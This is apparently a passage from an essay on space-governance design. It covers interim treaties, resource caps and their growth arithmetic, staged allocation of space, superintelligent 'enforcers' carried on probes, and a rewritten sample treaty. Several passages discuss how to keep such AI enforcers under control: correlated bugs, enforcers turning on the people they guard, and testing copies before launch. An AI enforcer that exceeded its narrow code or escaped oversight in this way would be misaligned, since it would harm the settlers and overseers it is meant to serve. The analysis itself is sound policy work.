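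MacAskill treats Intelsat as a successful temporary commitment, and the United States, its strongest member, did give up control. But the interim agreement was to stay in force until permanent rules replaced it, even if the talks failed, and the American share could not fall below 50.5% in the meantime. Other countries had some leverage because they had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A company with a finished fleet needs no one else's cooperation and might stop negotiating. Officials should suspect that someone prefers the temporary rules if the report on permanent ones is late.

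### Triggers and caps

MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such a rule easily because it restricts nobody today. But if the space economy then doubled every year relative to Earth's, it would overtake Earth's in less than seven years, so the inspectors and courts would have to be ready before the trigger.

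The trigger might also never take effect. Economists measure an economy mostly by what people pay for, so a company that built a Dyson swarm with its own robots and sold nothing would hardly appear in the figures. Officials should compare recorded sales with the power that machines in space collect. If power grows much faster than sales, the trigger is based on the wrong measure, and the drafters should restate it in watts.

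A cap lets people use space up to a limit. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and Milligan, the philosopher who reviewed Deudney's book, propose using no more than an eighth of the solar system's resources. They chose an eighth because only three doublings separate it from the whole. If use grows by a fraction g each year, the time from the cap to exhaustion is

T = ln 8 / ln(1 + g)

At 3.5% annual growth, roughly the rate at which iron use has grown since the start of the Industrial Revolution, this is about 60 years. Mining Technology reports that Elvis and Milligan expect the change to a new kind of economy to take around 50 years, so the cap leaves about ten years to spare.

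Faster growth removes that margin. Elvis thinks robots could raise the rate to about 10%. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy roughly doubles every year even in the deliberate slowdown in *AI 2040*.

| Growth in use each year | Time until the cap | Time from the cap to exhaustion | Cap that would leave 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 400 years | 60 years | 18% |
| 10% | 145 years | 22 years | 0.9% |
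| 100% | 20 years | 3 years | About one part in a million billion |

The drafters would do better to fix the time left before use reaches the total than to fix the fraction that may be used. They could limit use to (1 + g)^(−50) of the total, where g is the annual growth rate, and update g every year. This would leave 50 years of growth at the current rate, though at 100% growth it would amount to a ban. A rising growth rate is the warning to act on, because it can appear long before anyone is near the limit.

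Countries sharing a cap also need to agree on how to divide it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they start equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years. If each country used space in proportion to its economy, the United States would get about 90% of what the cap allowed. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis and Milligan want the rule to be flexible. For example, settlers might use more than an eighth of Mars if people protected more of the asteroid belt in return.

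### Letting some launches through

With case-by-case approval, the assembly can allow a harmless craft without first defining harmlessness, and can apply the tests for exceptions to each request. But it is hard to get many governments to agree repeatedly. 80,000 Hours warns that serious delays in space may require more multilateral agreement than is feasible, and considers it especially promising to decide in advance how to allocate property and resolve disputes.

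Approval may also come to depend on countries' power. In *AI 2040*, countries prohibit an AI training method if a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this merely lets the United States and China use force in a well-informed way, whereas real agreements limit what the strong can bargain for. An official could check for this by sending the approving panel some applications twice, once under a powerful country's name and once under a weak one's. If the answers differ, the panel is basing its decisions on who applied rather than on the launch.

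MacAskill suggests exempting travel beyond the solar system if somebody verifies that its purpose is scientific. This would help the assembly learn things it could not learn by waiting. But a purpose is easy to fake, and Japan killed thousands of whales under scientific permits after the whaling moratorium began. The exemption should depend on what the craft can do. A craft with no brakes and no replicator can photograph a planet but can't stay there. Inspectors should refuse any craft that carries equipment its experiment does not need. They should also check each craft's course, because it could hit something, and at a tenth of the speed of light each kilogram carries about as much energy as a hundred-kiloton bomb.

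### Releasing space in stages

A framework could also open part of space now and leave the rest for later. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* tentatively suggests handing out a tenth of all resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another after a thousand, and so on. One critic of the scenario would instead allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process.

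Both plans would let people correct the first round's mistakes in the second, but their first rounds differ greatly in size. One would start with a tenth of the reachable universe, which is about two billion galaxies. The other would start with the sphere within 1,000 light-years, which holds perhaps ten or twenty million stars, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way's. The waits could also become too long. If they kept growing tenfold, the ninth tranche would come after a billion years, and by then, on Ord's figures, about a fifth of the galaxies now within reach would be out of reach.

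Settlers at the edge of the first shell would be much closer to the second than anyone on Earth, and could take it early unless stopped. People might also copy themselves to win later rounds. The critic would count a person and their copies as one, and would ban the sale of shares so that rich buyers couldn't undo the division. The plan may fail if the winners of the first round start asking for later rounds to be divided according to existing holdings.

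### An enforcer on every probe

Something has to stop the settlers at the edge of a shell, and a government on Earth is too far away to do it. Empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, but a message takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent enforcer, an idea the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing.

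The enforcer would stay stronger than anyone in the settlement it travelled with and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. It would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale or triggering a disaster that could destroy everyone. The main example of such a disaster is vacuum decay, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that somebody with fully developed technology could trigger it on purpose. Otherwise the settlers would govern themselves. They could ask the enforcer to uphold contracts with distant partners, and it would accept changes to its rules from legitimate authorities.

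The proposal would allow far more variety than a ban, and the assembly could keep deciding after the launch. Yet its authors admit that "It's a lock-in event", and they would probably oppose it if engineers could not guarantee that the enforcers would uphold only the narrow code. A code that is too broad and hard to change might stop moral progress, but somebody might remove the protections if changing it is too easy. Parrack, who long resisted strong space governance for fear of tyranny, suggests locking in definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" only softly, so that people can amend them later.

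Identical enforcers would share any bug. Suppose a design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If every probe carries the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the enforcers fail. With ten designs whose flaws are independent, the chance that all fail is negligible, but the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10%. Using ten designs is therefore safer if the main worry is enforcers turning on everyone they guard, but using one is safer if a single unguarded system could destroy the universe.

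The paper suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. That would end the surveillance but leave nobody to prevent extreme suffering. Before launching any enforcers, officials could run copies of them near home and send the copies the same hard cases and rule changes. If two copies disagree, or one fails to confirm a change, the design isn't ready to launch.

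### Deciding that the deliberation is over

A ban that ends on a condition can adapt to what people learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until people have developed and implemented proper safeguards, potentially for decades, and would build up to the full agreement in stages. Somebody has to certify when such a condition is met. The body enforcing the ban shouldn't do this, because it might be shut down when the ban ends, and neither should a company waiting to launch. It seems best to have an independent auditor gather the evidence and an assembly vote on whether the condition is met.

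Agreement on one moral view, or on several views whose followers can live side by side, would be the clearest evidence. But the assembly may never agree, so the auditor should also track whether arguments are still changing people's minds and whether researchers have answered the main factual questions, such as whether defence beats attack in space.

Vote totals are a poor measure of whether deliberation has ended. Suppose the assembly stays split 99 to 81 for ten years. If no delegate has changed sides, another ten years of debate will probably add little. If nine delegates a year have moved in each direction, people are still responding to something. It could be propaganda, so the auditor might compare people who have studied the best arguments on both sides with similar people who haven't. A faction could end the deliberation early by making its members' views permanent, or prolong it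 by having them change sides on purpose. A random sample of citizens would be harder to manipulate than 180 delegates.

If views stop changing before the two sides agree, the assembly needs a fallback that it chose before anyone knew who would benefit. One possibility is to divide star systems in proportion to support. With 100 systems and a 55–45 split, settlers would get 55 and preservers would keep 45 wild. But a side that likes the fallback has a reason to refuse every other deal. The drafters could reduce that temptation by giving each side only 80% of its share, 44 and 36 systems, and reserving the other 20 for later generations. The two sides would then have 20 systems to gain by agreeing. Unfortunately, the reserved systems would stay wild until then, so this would put much more pressure to agree on the settlers than on the preservers.

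No division of this kind would satisfy people who think even one settlement full of suffering is too many. They need a rule that applies in every system, which again requires an enforcer on every probe.

### The sample draft rewritten

**Article 1.** *No one may attack another. The enforcer may use force only to stop an attack, uphold these articles or carry out a decision of the assembly.*

This adds the exception for the enforcer that the original wording lacked, but 120 delegates could now send an unbeatable force against the other 60.

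**Article 2.** *No one may build an AI able to overpower the enforcer.*

This stays as it was, with no expiry date, because an expiry date would give every party a reason to prepare for the day it lapsed. This also gives the enforcer a monopoly that only a two-thirds vote can end.

**Article 3.** *The assembly decides by two-thirds who may settle or use space, how far people may alter their minds for good, and who may create new minds. Existing governments decide everything else. The assembly may not abolish elections or punish criticism. Nothing anyone does before it decides creates a claim, a vote or a right to compensation. A simple majority may freeze any new kind of act for two years while the assembly considers adding it to this list.*

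The list replaces "all other questions", which had put even tennis on the agenda. The freeze on claims reduces the reward for rushing, and the two-year power covers inventions that nobody foresaw. A hostile majority could misuse that power by freezing one harmless act after another.

**Article 4.** *No craft that can copy itself or carries minds may leave the solar system. Other craft may leave after inspection, at up to a tenth of the speed of light. No party, or group acting together, may capture more than a trillionth of the Sun's light in space, and several parties must jointly control any large launcher. The ban on self-copying craft ends after ten years unless 61 delegates renew it, after twenty unless 91 do, and every ten years after that unless 120 do. If it ends, such craft may leave at the same speed, with a tracking beacon and no minds aboard. Anything faster needs 120 votes and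 must carry an enforcer that obeys the assembly's later decisions.*

The limit on captured sunlight stops a party from using a ban to prepare for launch, the way Soviet nuclear planners used a moratorium to prepare tests. If a third of the captured light became useful power, a party at the limit would have more than six times the energy humanity uses today, but it would need over a thousand years to launch three thousand probes at 80% of the speed of light.

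The speed limit makes launches easier to reverse if the ban lapses. A pursuer at 0.9c could catch a probe travelling at 0.1c before it reached Alpha Centauri, even if the pursuer left 37 years later. The 99 delegates who favour launches could therefore get slow probes after twenty years, and the other 81 would still have decades to persuade them. The assembly should not require the AI enforcer sooner, since even its proposers want guarantees that nobody can yet give.

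Preservers can fairly object that 37 years is no protection if the assembly can't agree to send a pursuer. They would need 120 votes to order the interception, and they began with 81. A provision that let 81 delegates order it would protect them better, but it would also let a minority destroy other people's probes.

**Article 5.** *Adults may change their own minds. No government, employer, church or party may require a permanent change, and anyone who sells one must first offer a version that wears off. Delegates who make their views on a listed question permanent lose their seats.*

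This leaves private citizens free and puts most of the duties on people who hold office, sell the technology or could pressure others to use it. A version of the procedure that wears off would let buyers judge the change when they were no longer under its influence, as the Parkinson's patient did when doctors switched off his stimulator. The article is weakest on detection, because a delegate could have the procedure in secret and inspectors could be sure only by examining the delegate's mind. Records from clinics and AI companies would catch some cases, and term limits would reduce the damage from the rest.

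**Article 6.** *No one may run more minds that might be conscious than the assembly allows. It estimates their number from computing power, and raises the limit for every party in equal steps. New minds have a representative but no vote until the assembly decides otherwise. Anyone who shuts one down must store a complete copy at their own expense. This article lapses after five years unless 91 delegates renew it.*

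The equal steps are modelled on *AI 2040*, in which both powers raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. The plan depends on finding the chips, and *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of those that already exist. But better hardware and algorithms could eventually let a few scattered machines do what now takes a huge data centre, so this article comes up for renewal sooner than the ban on probes.

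The drafters could make counting easier by letting only one organisation build the most advanced systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours giving a multilateral project at least a short-term monopoly, partly so that it could pause for a few months at a time. But a monopoly would concentrate a great deal of power, and it wouldn't cover simple systems that might suffer.

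If these minds are conscious, Article 6 subjects people to a quota and denies them a vote because of how they were created. Supporters can answer only that, without the article, whoever owns the most computers would choose the electorate. That is a good reason for a short delay, but it gets weaker each time the assembly renews the article without deciding what the new minds are owed.

**Article 7.** *In its first year the assembly adopts a fallback for each listed question. An auditor independent of the enforcer reports every year on whether views are still changing. A question that remains open after fifty years goes to its fallback.*

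The assembly must choose the fallback early because its members will know less then about who stands to gain, though they will also know less about everything else. If they choose badly, one side will have fifty years to protect the fallback.
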